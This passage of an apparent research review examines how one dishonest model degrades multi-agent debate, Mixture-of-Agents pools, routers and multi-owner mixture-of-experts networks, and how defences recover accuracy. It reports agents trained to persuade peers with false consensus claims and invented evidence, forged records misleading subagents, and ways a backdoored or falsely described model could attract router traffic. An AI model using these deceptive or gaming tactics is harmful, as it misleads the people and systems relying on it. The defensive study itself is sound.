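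The rate on mathematics stayed nearly the same, but many individual answers changed. In 78 cases a GPT-4.1 participant ended with the right answer in the clean panel and a wrong one in the contaminated panel, and in another 78 the opposite happened. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that the hostile copy kept some debates stuck on a wrong answer, while in others it stopped the honest members from persuading each other to abandon a right one.

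### How much suspicion a newcomer can bear

An operator rarely knows whether a new participant is honest. If the participant is hostile with probability q, adding it improves results on average when (1 − q) times the gain from an honest participant exceeds q times the loss from a hostile one. This is true when q < gain / (gain + loss).

Nilayam and colleagues apply this formula to the harmful-revision rate. For the large Llamas the gain is 53.9 points and the loss 0.9, so the newcomer is worth adding unless it is hostile with a probability above 98.4%. That number depends on the very rate that hides most of the damage. Applying the formula to final accuracy gives quite different thresholds:

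| Panel | Threshold from harmful revisions | Threshold from final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 98.4% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 87.6% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, school mathematics | 76.5% | 34% |

For the large Llamas, an honest newcomer adds 29.3 points of accuracy and a hostile one removes 20.0, which gives 59%. The 96% for GPT-4.1 depends on a loss of only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

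Even by the lower thresholds, adding the newcomer is usually worthwhile, since few operators would consider a model they thought had a one-in-three chance of being hostile. If a hostile newcomer reduced the large Llamas' accuracy to zero, the threshold would still be 41%. But the formula counts losing a right answer as no worse than missing an improvement. Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who cares more about avoiding new errors should demand a lower probability of hostility.

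### A participant trained to persuade

The hostile models in those experiments were only instructed to defend a wrong answer. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one to persuade. They had it debate three honest copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. The hostile model was smaller than the models it was trying to mislead.

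The honest participants answered 68.9% of the questions correctly without the insider and 25.4% with it. These figures exclude the insider's own answers, so those answers don't account for any of the drop. The accuracy of a majority vote among the three honest participants fell by the same amount, from 69.1% to 25.6%. A proportional loss for one insider among four participants would be about 17 points, but accuracy fell by more than 43. Earlier attacks that the researchers ran in the same setting left accuracy between 42.8% and 60.1%.

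The counting model can't produce a drop this large. With one dishonest participant in four, three rounds multiply accuracy by at least 3/4, 7/8 and 11/12 in turn, even if the honest participants start with almost no counts of their own. Accuracy would fall from 68.9% to about 41% at worst.

The arguments must therefore have mattered, and another comparison confirms it. An untrained version of the same model, defending the same wrong answers, left the honest debaters' accuracy at 61.0%. The two versions cast identical votes, so the difference of nearly 36 points in accuracy comes entirely from what they wrote.

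The attack worked about as well on four other sets of questions. Ju and colleagues also tested it in a game in which three honest participants start at random whole numbers from 0 to 20 and try to meet at one number within ten rounds. The honest participants met in 46% of games without an insider and in 14% with one. But a participant that moved at random also lowered the rate, to 30%, so honest participants in this game are easy to disrupt.

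The insider's effect also depended on its position. The insider had no effect when it could communicate with only one honest participant, either at the end of a chain or at the edge of a star with a stubborn participant in the centre. It also had no effect on Gemma-3-12B, one of the other models the researchers tried.

### Conformity

Participants that conform to the majority can be safer or more vulnerable than participants that only count answers. Suppose a pool of five has one dishonest member and there are two possible answers. After the first round, every honest participant adopts the answer with the most support, counting the dishonest member's answer. They all end up right if at least three of the four honest participants started out right.

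| Honest accuracy before discussion | After adopting the majority's answer |
|---|---|
| 90% | 94.8% |
| 70% | 65.2% |
| 50% | 31.3% |

Conformity helps this pool only if the honest participants are right more than about 77% of the time, rather than the usual 50%. The figures assume that the honest participants make their first mistakes independently.

Conformity also makes the damage harder to undo. In a plain vote where each honest participant is right 70% of the time, discarding the dishonest ballot and breaking ties at random raises the pool's accuracy to 78.4%. Once everyone has conformed, the honest participants all give the same answer, so discarding the dishonest ballot leaves accuracy at 65.2%.

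The trained insider exploited conformity by often claiming that the group had already agreed on the wrong answer, according to Ju and colleagues. Checking the actual answers would expose the false claim, but a participant that relies on its peers' summaries might believe it.

### Confident wording

The insider also asserted its answers very confidently. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied how a judge responds to such confidence. One model explained a true answer in neutral language, another argued forcefully for a common misconception, and a third, of the same type, chose the answer it judged true and rated its own confidence. All five models they tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence.

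Most of the models made the fewest confident misjudgements when both sides wrote 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers lack the detail needed to tell truth from falsehood, and that very long ones give emotional language more opportunity to persuade. However, the false answer was always the forceful one, so the experiment can't show how much the wording contributed. It also used a single exchange and a judge, whereas debaters in a pool already have their own answers to defend.

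Nilayam and colleagues had a dishonest GPT-4.1 defend wrong answers to 100 mathematics problems in four styles, from an answer with no reasoning to a long false derivation. The honest members' flip rates were 7.5%, 5.4%, 5.8% and 10.0%, with no consistent trend. However, Amayuelas and colleagues found that on questions about common misconceptions, groups of GPT-4o lost 5.0 points over the debate, instead of gaining 2.6, when the dishonest member used more persuasive arguments.

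These findings are compatible if wording matters most where participants can't easily check an argument. GPT-4.1 can rework a calculation and find the error, however confidently a peer presents it. Participants can't check a factual answer this way, and a small model may be unable to check even a calculation. None of the experiments gave the same participants both kinds of question, which would have tested this explanation.

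### Groups that resisted

Larger groups of capable models can often withstand one dishonest participant. In *When Allies Turn Foes*, Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025) grouped one dishonest participant with one to five honest ones and ran three rounds of discussion on questions about general knowledge, medicine and common sense. The table shows how many points of accuracy each group lost between the first round and the third.

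| Model | 1 honest | 2 honest | 3 honest | 4 honest | 5 honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58 | 45 | 34 | 25 | 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 31 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52 | 32 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 14 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

If an always-wrong participant lowered accuracy only in proportion to its share of the group, a group with one honest participant would lose at most 50 points. Three of the four models lost more than that. With five honest participants, the proportional loss is a sixth of their accuracy, or about 13 points if they are right 80% of the time. Llama, GPT-4.1-mini and QwQ lost between 5 and 8. As their groups grew, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini went from losing more than the proportional amount to losing less, while QwQ lost less throughout. Adding a second saboteur removed much of this protection. Groups with five honest copies of GPT-4.1-mini then lost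 13 points, and those with five copies of QwQ lost 20.

Conformity probably explains much of the benefit of larger groups. In the counting model, going from one honest participant to five reduces the loss by a factor of 2.6 at most. GPT-4.1-mini's loss shrank by a factor of more than six and Llama's by almost ten, which suggests that participants gave a clear majority more weight than a simple count would. Zhang and colleagues describe a participant that was misled by the saboteur but returned to the majority after looking at the others' answers. They also found that honest participants changed their answers less often in larger groups.

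This contradicts the finding by Amayuelas and colleagues that larger groups lose accuracy at a similar rate. Their choice of questions may explain the difference. They tested group size on common misconceptions, where the honest participants may already lean towards the wrong answer and so have no correct majority to follow.

A group's resistance also depends on what it is discussing. Zhang and colleagues score resistance from 0 to 1, based on how many of the honest participants hold out and for how long. Groups of GPT-4.1-mini with one saboteur scored 0.81 on questions they could answer from their own knowledge, 0.67 on questions about long texts and 0.70 on questions involving social stereotypes.

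Sometimes the honest participant makes the bad one less harmful. In *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) paired models to discuss 100 harmful requests and scored the toxicity of their replies from 0 to 1. When a Llama-2 model with harmful instructions debated a harmless one, its toxicity fell from 0.620 to 0.426 in two rounds, while its partner's rose from 0.279 to 0.358. When the harmful model was asked to reconsider its replies without a partner, its toxicity fell only to 0.527.

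The bad participant improved because it revised its answers. In the counting model, when all participants revise in the same way, the bad one gains what the others lose. The Llama pair did somewhat better, since their average toxicity fell from 0.45 to 0.39. A pair of older GPT-3 models did much worse, with toxicity rising from 0.198 to 0.671 in the neutral one and from 0.672 to 0.826 in the harmful one. Debate may improve a weak or accidentally corrupted participant, but it is unlikely to improve one that never changes its answer.

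### Making honest debaters harder to mislead

The simplest defence is to warn the honest participants that one of the others might be trying to mislead them. When Amayuelas and colleagues did this, accuracy generally rose, but not for every model, and they considered the warning insufficient.

Changes to the procedure also help. Zhang and colleagues found that groups resisted a saboteur best when everyone answered at the same time and saw the others' answers only in the next round. Groups resisted worst when participants spoke in turn from the start, because a false answer could spread within a single round. Groups were also harder to mislead if the saboteur joined only after the honest participants had agreed. This shows the value of letting honest participants start without the saboteur, but an operator can't arrange that without knowing which participant is dishonest.

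Asking participants to reflect on their previous answers also made groups of GPT-3.5 more resistant to a dishonest peer. Some participants identified a peer that had misled them, and others became less likely to change answers that were already right. But reflection may make participants equally unlikely to change a wrong answer.

Ju and colleagues tried three existing methods of filtering incoming messages in their debates, and these gave only partial protection against the trained insider. Without an insider, accuracy stayed at about 68% with each method.

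| Defence | Accuracy with the insider |
|---|---|
| None | 25.4% |
| CP-WBFT, which limits messages by confidence | 32.3% |
| SAC, in which recipients filter messages by meaning | 36.8% |
| W-MSR, a numerical filter | 46.1% |
| Training the honest participants | 68.8% |

The best filter recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy. In the number game, CP-WBFT raised the success rate of honest groups from 46% to 72%, but groups with the insider still succeeded only 14% of the time. A defence can therefore improve cooperation among honest participants without protecting them against a skilled opponent.

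Training the honest participants worked much better. Ju and colleagues ran an earlier version of the insider against the honest model and sampled several replies to each situation. They then trained the model to prefer replies that matched its answer in the same debate without the insider. The trained participants scored 71.3% with no insider and 68.8% with one. The training also carried over to the strongest of the earlier attacks, against which trained participants scored 68.1% and untrained ones 42.8%.

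Nobody retrained the insider against these participants, so the result shows resistance to known attackers and says little about one that adapts.

The training also rewards consistency even when the original answer was wrong. This did no visible harm among copies of one model, which gain little from one another's answers, but it might in a mixed pool. The large Llamas in Nilayam and colleagues' experiment gained 27 points because they abandoned their own answers after reading a better model's work. Ju and colleagues did not test whether their trained participants would still do that.

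## When one model writes the final answer from the others' drafts

In a Mixture-of-Agents, one model reads the others' drafts and writes the final answer alone. In a debate, participants can respond to a false claim in the next round, and the final vote counts them all equally. The model writing the final answer can discard a bad draft that a vote would have counted, but it can also base its answer on one false draft when two others are true.

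### From drafts to an answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, introduced the method. A small version, known as 3-3-1 after the number of models in each layer, works like this:

1. Three models, called proposers, each answer the user's question alone.
2. Three more models (often the same ones again) each receive the question and all three drafts, and write an improved draft.
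3. The aggregator receives the question and the three improved drafts, and writes the final answer. Its instructions warn that some drafts may be biased or wrong.

Text passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so a proposer never sees how the others respond to its draft. The three models in the second layer don't see one another's work either, so if one is dishonest, the honest ones can't reply to its draft before the aggregator reads it.

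Despite the similar name, a mixture-of-experts combines sub-networks inside one model, whereas a Mixture-of-Agents passes text between whole models. The aggregator reads the other models' drafts to decide what to use from each. In a mixture-of-experts, a gate makes the comparable choice by calculating a weight for each sub-network.

Wang and colleagues tested six open models in three layers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons won, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Together, the six models scored 65.1%, while GPT-4o scored 57.5%. The win rate measures the judge's preferences, so a false answer that reads well can still win.

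The choice of aggregator mattered more than the choice of models writing the drafts. With the same six models writing drafts, a two-layer pool scored 61.3% with Qwen1.5-110B as aggregator and 41.5% with dbrx-instruct. When Qwen stayed as aggregator and a single model supplied all the drafts, scores ranged only from 53.3% to 63.8%. WizardLM's drafts led to the highest of these scores, but WizardLM scored 52.9% as an aggregator.

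Using only WizardLM's drafts also gave slightly better results than using drafts from all six models. This fits a later analysis by Li and colleagues, cited in *VeriMoA* (2025), which found that results depend more on the quality of the drafts than on their diversity. An operator may therefore gain little by adding unfamiliar models for variety.

### One deceptive model in seven

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, put dishonest models into a 3-3-1 pool. The aggregator, Llama-3.1-70B, was always honest. On AlpacaEval, the deceptive models argued against a good answer and were allowed to invent evidence.

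The pool's length-controlled win rate fell from 49.2% to 37.9% when Llama-3.1-405B, one of the three second-layer models, was deceptive instead of honest. The aggregator scores 38.1% without any drafts, so one deceptive model cancelled the benefit of the other five models' drafts. Even if the deceptive model would have scored zero alone, its proportional share of the loss in a pool of seven would be only 7 points. The pool lost more than 11, so it amplified the harm.

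Other deceptive models in the same position did less damage. Mixtral-8x22B lowered the score by 4.5 points and Llama-3.1-8B lowered it by 7.0. The much smaller Llama did more damage than Mixtral, which does not fit Wolf and colleagues' conclusion that larger deceivers are more dangerous. But each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of these two may be due to chance.

In two of the paper's examples, the aggregator resisted a deceptive draft when it could check the claim itself, but was swayed when it couldn't. In the first, a user asks what soil suits a cactus. The honest drafts all recommended loose soil that drains well, while the deceptive one cited invented studies in favour of clay and silt. The aggregator, which had no way to look up the studies, called the matter an "ongoing debate" and suggested a mixture with some clay. In the second, a user has 12 eggs, drops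 2, eats 5 and asks how many are left. The deceptive draft argued for 5.8, but the aggregator could redo the subtraction and still answered 5.

### Questions about a text the aggregator can't see

The second test used 500 hard questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens and four possible answers per question. The aggregator saw the question but not the passage. The other six models had the passage, and the honest ones were also told which answer was right. They couldn't state it, but could write an explanation that pointed towards it.

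Wolf and colleagues used two kinds of deceiver. A promoter gets the same instructions as an honest model, but with a wrong answer marked as right, so it resembles an honest participant with bad information. An opposer argues for the wrong answer and against the right one, and does not have to stick to the passage.

In the worst case, each model had only part of the passage, Mixtral-8x22B was the aggregator, and one model in the second layer was an opposer. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%, a drop of 48.5 percentage points, or about 52% of the original accuracy. The paper's introduction gives 53%, which matches the percentage-point drop from 97.2%, the accuracy one of its tables lists for the honest pool. With neither drafts nor passage, Mixtral scored 37.9%.

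Hardly any of this loss came from the missing information, since accuracy was 89.4% when the researchers removed the opposer's draft altogether. The aggregator chose the opposer's answer on about half the questions, even though the other two drafts were honest. A vote would have prevented most of the loss, because the two honest second-layer models had the right answer in their instructions and would presumably have outvoted the opposer nearly every time.

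### What made the damage larger or smaller

The 48.5-point drop occurred under several unfavourable conditions at once. The table shows accuracy on QuALITY with one opposer in the second layer. Honest pools scored between 93% and 99%.

| Aggregator | Passage | Opposer reads the first drafts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | Whole | Yes | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Whole | Yes | 87.8% |
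| Llama-3.1-8B | Whole | Yes | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Split | Yes | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Split | No | 68.5% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Split | Yes | 68.7% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Split | No | 44.3% |

When all six drafting models were opposers and had the whole passage, accuracy with the 70B aggregator fell from 97.4% to 8.2%. One opposer cost the same pool 9.6 points, less than a seventh of that loss (about 13 points), so this pool diluted the harm. Splitting the passage among the drafting models was enough to make the pool amplify the harm instead, probably because honest drafts became less useful. On one question, all three honest drafting models reported that their part of the passage didn't mention the relevant character.

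More deceivers did more damage. With the whole passage and the 70B aggregator, three opposers (two in the first layer and one in the second) lowered accuracy to 39.2%, and four lowered it to 29.4%. Promoters did less damage: one lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, and four lowered it to 61.6%. On AlpacaEval, two deceptive models in the second layer lowered the win rate from 48.3% to 38.1%, and three lowered it to 24.7%.

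The effect of position depended on whether the deceivers read honest drafts. When three opposers filled the second layer, accuracy was 64.2% if they had read the honest proposers' drafts and 9.0% if they hadn't. Some truth from the honest drafts evidently carried over into the dishonest ones. Telling promoters in these positions to ignore or question the drafts made no clear difference, but withholding the drafts did.

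With three opposers in the first layer, accuracy was 23.2%. This is more troubling because every model in the second layer was honest, had the whole passage and had the right answer marked. Those models still repeated enough of the opposers' arguments to mislead the aggregator on most questions. An honest model in the middle of the chain can pick up a false argument, as a debater can, and the aggregator then gets that argument from a more trustworthy source.

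Larger aggregators resisted deception better on QuALITY, though most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval, a deceptive Mixtral lowered the 8B aggregator's score by 6.2 points and the two larger ones' scores by 4.5 each, differences small enough to be due to chance. With six opposers, the 405B aggregator scored 8.4%, no better than the 70B one, because none of the drafts were honest.

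### Defences modelled on the election of a doge

Wolf and colleagues based some of their four defences on how the Venetian Republic elected its doge, the head of state. The election alternated lotteries and votes, which made it hard for one family to control the result. All four defences are unsupervised, meaning they need no examples of honest and dishonest drafts, and act on the drafts that go to the aggregator.

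- Dropout & Vote has the aggregator answer once for every possible selection of drafts. Three drafts make seven selections: each draft alone, each pair, and all three. The most common of the seven answers wins.
- Dropout & Cluster collects the same seven answers, but converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm sorts them into two groups by similarity. The software discards the smaller group, and the aggregator writes a final answer from the larger one. This also works for free text, where no two answers match exactly.
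- Cluster & Filter sorts the drafts themselves into two groups, discards the smaller group and sends the rest to the aggregator. It is much cheaper, because the aggregator runs only once.
- Cluster & Prompt discards nothing. It tells the aggregator which drafts fell into which group and leaves the judgement to it.

The researchers tested these defences against the most damaging single deceivers. On QuALITY, the most damaging was an opposer that ignored the first drafts, in a pool with a split passage. The recovery rate is the share of the undefended pool's wrong answers that the defence corrected.

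| Defence | QuALITY, Mixtral aggregator | Recovery rate, Mixtral | QuALITY, Llama-3.1-70B aggregator | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | – | 69% | 37.9% |
| Cluster & Prompt | 55% | 33% | 77% | – |
| Dropout & Vote | 61% | 36% | 82% | – |
| Dropout & Cluster | 80% | 68% | 90% | 50.1% |
| Cluster & Filter | 82% | 72% | 90% | 50.2% |
| Honest pool | 92% | – | 95% | 49.2% |

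Removing the suspicious text worked far better than pointing it out. Once the aggregator had read the opposer's argument, a hint that the argument came from a minority corrected only a third of the errors.

### What the defences assume about the majority

Wolf and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the models just before the aggregator are deceptive. In a 3-3-1 pool, this means at most one of those three models is deceptive.

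Their reasoning for Dropout & Vote shows why. Suppose drafts A and B are honest and C is false. The aggregator answers correctly from A, from B and from both together, and wrongly from C alone. The vote then depends on the three selections that mix C with honest drafts, and it goes wrong only if C misleads the aggregator in all three. If C does so with probability p each time, independently, the pool is right with probability

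1 − p³

If p is one half, roughly the opposer's success rate against Mixtral, the formula gives 87.5%, but the measured accuracy was 61%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the independence assumption fails, since all three selections contain the same false draft and an aggregator that accepts it once will probably accept it again. The formula also assumes that a single honest draft is always enough, which is doubtful when its writer saw only part of the passage.

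If two of the three drafts are false and support the same wrong answer, the pool is right only if the aggregator resists the false drafts in all three mixed selections, which has probability (1 − p)³. The defence helps deceivers once they are in the majority. When p is one half, the pool is right 12.5% of the time, whereas an aggregator that read all three drafts together would be right half the time.

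Cluster & Filter has a similar weakness. Sorting three different drafts into two groups always leaves one by itself, so the filter discards exactly one. If two deceivers agree, it will probably discard the honest draft. It also discards a draft when every model is honest, and that draft may come from the only model that saw the relevant part of the text. The published results all include a deceiver, so they don't show how much the filter harms the final answer when every model is honest. None of the deceivers adapted to the filter.

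Honest participants can also form a mistaken majority, because language models often make the same errors. False drafts in the first layer can lead honest second-layer models to agree on a false answer, which a filter on the last drafts would then keep. An alternative to trusting the majority is to use a supervisor outside the pool. Yang and colleagues report that this recovered an average of 95.3% of the initial performance.

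None of the four defences helps if the aggregator is untrustworthy. It can ignore every draft, no matter how many honest proposers there are, and nothing downstream checks what it writes. Wolf and colleagues didn't test this case, but the 20-point gap between Qwen and dbrx-instruct with the same proposers shows how much even an honest aggregator can lower the score.

### How realistic is an aggregator that can't see the source?

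An ordinary Mixture-of-Agents sends the user's whole request to every layer, so the aggregator would read any passage the user pasted in. The AlpacaEval result is therefore the better guide to a chat service, while the QuALITY result applies to systems that split the reading among models. The QuALITY test's rules also distort its result in both directions, because honest models had the answer key but could only hint at what it contained.

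Pools whose members can all work on the question themselves seem to lose much less accuracy. In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), one of three models deliberately gave wrong answers to questions from MMLU-Pro. Accuracy fell by 8.6 points in a debate, by 10 points in two other existing systems, and by 2.9 points with the paper's own method, which learns which models should communicate. These figures are consistent with a test of only 70 questions, in which 2.9 points would be two answers.

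But systems that split up the reading are in wide use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, can delegate a search through many files to subagents, often cheaper models, and work from their reports. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records among such files. When Claude Opus 5 searched the files itself in Claude Code, it accepted the forged claim in 1 of 180 cases. It accepted the claim in 75 cases when the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 was the subagent, and in none when the subagent was a second Opus 5. In the tests with subagents, the researchers removed the main model's access to the files, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would choose to delegate.

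Wang and Mannby also tested stronger aggregators than Wolf and colleagues had. A dishonest model misled a worker about a short fictional story, and the worker reported its conclusion to an aggregator that hadn't seen the story. Five aggregators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, gave the wrong answer in 94.7% to 98.0% of cases. When they were given the story, they made no errors in 780 trials.

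This supports Wolf and colleagues' finding that a better aggregator can't make up for missing evidence, but it isn't a replication. The aggregator had only one report and no honest draft to compare it with, so it could hardly have done otherwise. Neither experiment shows how a 2026 model would judge two honest drafts against one false one.

Access to the source doesn't always help either. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol read the files itself and still accepted one type of forgery, a notice claiming to correct an earlier record, in 172 of 180 cases. Precautions that take less work than rereading everything helped in a smaller test with 40 trials per condition. The main model was wrong in 15 trials without them, in 3 when the subagent had to quote the original record, and in 1 with a warning that the files might be unreliable.

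## Routing: sending each question, or each token, to a chosen expert

A routed pool has no vote or aggregator to correct a bad answer, so the harm a bad model can do depends mainly on how often the router chooses it.

### How a router learns to choose

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained routers to choose between a strong, expensive model such as GPT-4 and a weak, cheap one such as Mixtral-8x7B. The router reads the question and estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. It then compares that probability with a threshold α:

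use the strong model if P(strong wins | question) ≥ α, otherwise use the weak one

Suppose the threshold α is 0.6. A request for a synonym might get a probability of 0.3 and go to the weak model, while a request for a proof might get 0.8 and go to the strong one. Raising α saves money by sending more questions to the weak model.

Most of the training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers used about 65,000 of these comparisons, but the comparisons covered 64 models, so few involved any particular pair. To get around this, the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They added about 1,500 multiple-choice questions with known answers and about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

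The routers cut costs by more than half on public tests with little loss of quality. In one example, a router recovered half the difference in quality between the two models by sending about 37% of the questions to GPT-4. A random router would have had to send 50%.

The routers also worked with pairs of models that were not in their training data, so an operator can replace the strong model without retraining the router. But the router will send hard questions to the replacement even if it answers them badly. The router makes each choice before any model has answered, so bad answers won't change its behaviour unless somebody retrains it.

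The router in *GraphRouter* (Feng, Shen and You, 2024) chooses among ten models. It stores past results as a graph, in which links join points that represent tasks, questions and models. Each link between a question and a model records how well the model answered and what the answer cost. A neural network repeatedly updates the numbers that describe each point, using the numbers for the points linked to it, and then predicts which model best suits a new question. During training, the best model for each question is labelled 1 and the others 0.

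GraphRouter can add new models without being retrained. GPT-4o writes a short description of the new model's strengths, its price and how much text it can read, and software converts the description into numbers. The router also receives a few records of how the new model did on some training questions. According to Feng and colleagues, GraphRouter scored at least 12.3% better than earlier routers on their combined measure of quality and cost, and at least 9.5% better in a test with new models.

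### What a bad model costs a routed pool

Let e be the share of questions that the router sends to the bad model, b that model's accuracy, and a the accuracy of the models that answer the rest. The pool's accuracy is

(1 − e)a + eb

The table uses a = 0.74 and b = 0.10. In a pool of six, the bad model's proportional share of the harm is 10.7 points.

| Share sent to the bad model (e) | Pool's accuracy | Loss (points) | Effect in a pool of six |
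|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0 | No harm |
| 1/12 | 69% | 5.3 | Dilutes |
| 1/6 | 63% | 10.7 | Inherits |
| 1/2 | 42% | 32 | Amplifies |
| 1 | 10% | 64 | Amplifies |

The loss is e(a − b), and the proportional share in a pool of n models is (a − b)/n. Routing therefore makes the loss smaller than the proportional share if e is below 1/n and larger if e is above it, however bad the model is.

If the same six models instead voted between two answers, with independent errors and ties broken at random, they would be right about 77% of the time even with the bad model included. That is 14 percentage points better than a router that sends the bad model a sixth of the questions. Correlated errors would narrow the gap, but the bad model would still have only one vote, whereas a router can send it more than a sixth of the questions.

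Overall accuracy can hide severe harm on one subject. Suppose 5% of questions are medical, and the router sends 90% of those to a supposed medical specialist that is right only 10% of the time. Accuracy on medical questions falls to 16%, but accuracy over all questions falls only from 74% to 71%, which an operator might not notice.

### Why a router might favour a bad model

GraphRouter always picks the model with the highest predicted score. Under such a rule, a model that is only slightly ahead can receive far more questions than the others. If six models score within a point of one another on a mathematics benchmark and the bad one is narrowly ahead, a router trained on that benchmark could send it every mathematics question, making e 1 instead of 1/6 for that subject.

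If a router chooses models by their benchmark scores, a backdoored model can attract traffic by scoring well without cheating, then misuse that traffic later. A contributor could also inflate a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on the benchmark's questions.

A contributor's own claims are even less reliable. GPT-4o, rather than the models' developers, wrote the model descriptions in the GraphRouter experiments. But an operator might find it easier to use the description that comes with each model, and then a false claim of medical expertise could attract medical questions. Records of actual results would counteract a false claim if the operator collected enough of them.

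A contributor could also attract traffic by charging less, because GraphRouter weighs quality against cost, as Microsoft's router can. Even without an untrustworthy participant, a user can word a question so that the router sends it to a particular model.

Routers make large mistakes even when every model is honest. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) compared two routers that used different language models to read each question and choose a specialist. On mathematics tests, the mathematics specialist scored 50.4% alone, and the other models scored between 6.0% and 13.1%. The full set of models scored 41.5% with one router and 21.5% with the other.

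If the misdirected questions were of average difficulty, the exposure formula implies that the better router sent roughly a fifth to a quarter of the mathematics questions to the wrong model, and the worse one roughly two-thirds to three-quarters. Yang and colleagues have tested routers with a malicious model in the pool, as part of their comparison of pooling methods.

### Choosing experts inside one network

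In a mixture-of-experts, the gate makes similar choices among sub-networks at certain layers. For each token, it scores all the experts, keeps the k with the highest scores and adds up their outputs by weight:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight. The sum covers only the k chosen experts. The gate computes a score for each expert by multiplying x by a matrix with one row per expert. It then turns the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

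Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2. The first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two don't run at all. If the output of the first is 3 and that of the second is −1, the result is

0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × (−1) = 1.92

In a real network, each output is a list of thousands of numbers. Some networks calculate weights for all the experts before discarding the low-scoring ones, which would give the first two experts weights of 0.61 and 0.22.

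Because the layer adds the experts' outputs, an honest expert can offset a bad one but can't outvote it. If the second expert's output were −20 instead of −1, the result would be −3.21, even though that expert has only about a quarter of the weight. *BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general limit. If tampering changes each affected expert's output by at most Γ, and the gate gives those experts a total weight of m, the direct change in the layer's output is at most Γm. Here m acts much like e in a routed pool, but Γ may be large.

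An untrustworthy expert can do harm even if its average weight is small, because the gate chooses again for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer. An expert that the gate selects for 1% of tokens would take part in about five tokens of a 500-token answer at each layer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a single wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

Usually one developer trains all the experts and the gate together, so the experts aren't separate participants in the way that whole models are. They become separate participants when different organisations supply them.

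### Building one network from several owners' experts

FlexOlmo, developed by the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, lets organisations contribute to a model without handing over their data. Shi and colleagues describe the process in these steps:

1. Every data owner starts with the same public model. In the main experiments it had 7 billion weights and had trained on a trillion tokens of public text.
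2. Each owner builds a small mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model. One copy stays fixed, and the owner trains the other on its private data. The rest of the network also stays fixed, including the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.
3. The owner trains one row of the gate's matrix along with its expert. The row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents.
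4. An organiser puts the experts side by side in one network and stacks their rows to form the gate.

Each owner trains a new expert alongside the same fixed public expert, so that every new expert learns to work with it. Without this part of the training, the average score for a pool of four fell from 46.7 to 38.8. The organiser therefore relies on every owner to follow the shared procedure.

During training, each owner's expert competes only with the public one, so the owners' experts don't compete with one another until the network is assembled. To compensate, the method lowers the score of each owner's expert by a constant. The organiser can also tune the gate after assembly, using public texts that resemble each owner's private data.

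The full model had the public expert and seven specialists, with four experts active for each token. It averaged 52.4 across ten groups of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Every specialist scored below the public model when used alone, because each was good at its own subject and poor at most others.

On mathematics, the gate coped well with models that were weak but not malicious. Working alone, five of the seven specialists scored below 7%, and choosing among all eight models at random would have scored about 12%. The assembled network scored 48.5%, close to the mathematics specialist's 53.1%. A pool that averaged the output probabilities of two models for each question scored only 23.1%.

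### What a data owner controls

A malicious owner can do less to this network than someone who alters a whole model, because the owner supplies only one expert and one row of the gate, and can't change the attention layers or anyone else's expert.

But that row helps determine how often the gate chooses the owner's expert, so each contributor has some control over its own e, whereas a voter can't decide how many ballots it gets. The optional tuning would give the organiser some control over the rows, but each owner selects the public texts that represent its data. The organiser also can't inspect that data for planted examples, because the method is designed to keep it private.

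As a check, the organiser could count how often the gate chooses each expert. Shi and colleagues did this to study their model and found that text on a subject tended to activate the matching specialist, and that the gate often chose the public expert too. The count could reveal an expert that receives a lot of text outside its speciality, but not one that activates only on a trigger missing from the organiser's sample.

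The organiser can remove an expert by deleting it and its row in the gate, without further training. Removing the news expert made the network worse at writing news and left it about as good at unrelated tasks. Removal should also eliminate a backdoor stored in one expert, because the experts were trained separately. Tuning the gate weakens this separation slightly because it adjusts all the rows together. The organiser must also know which expert is bad, and in their experiments the researchers assumed honest owners whose data came from seven known sources.

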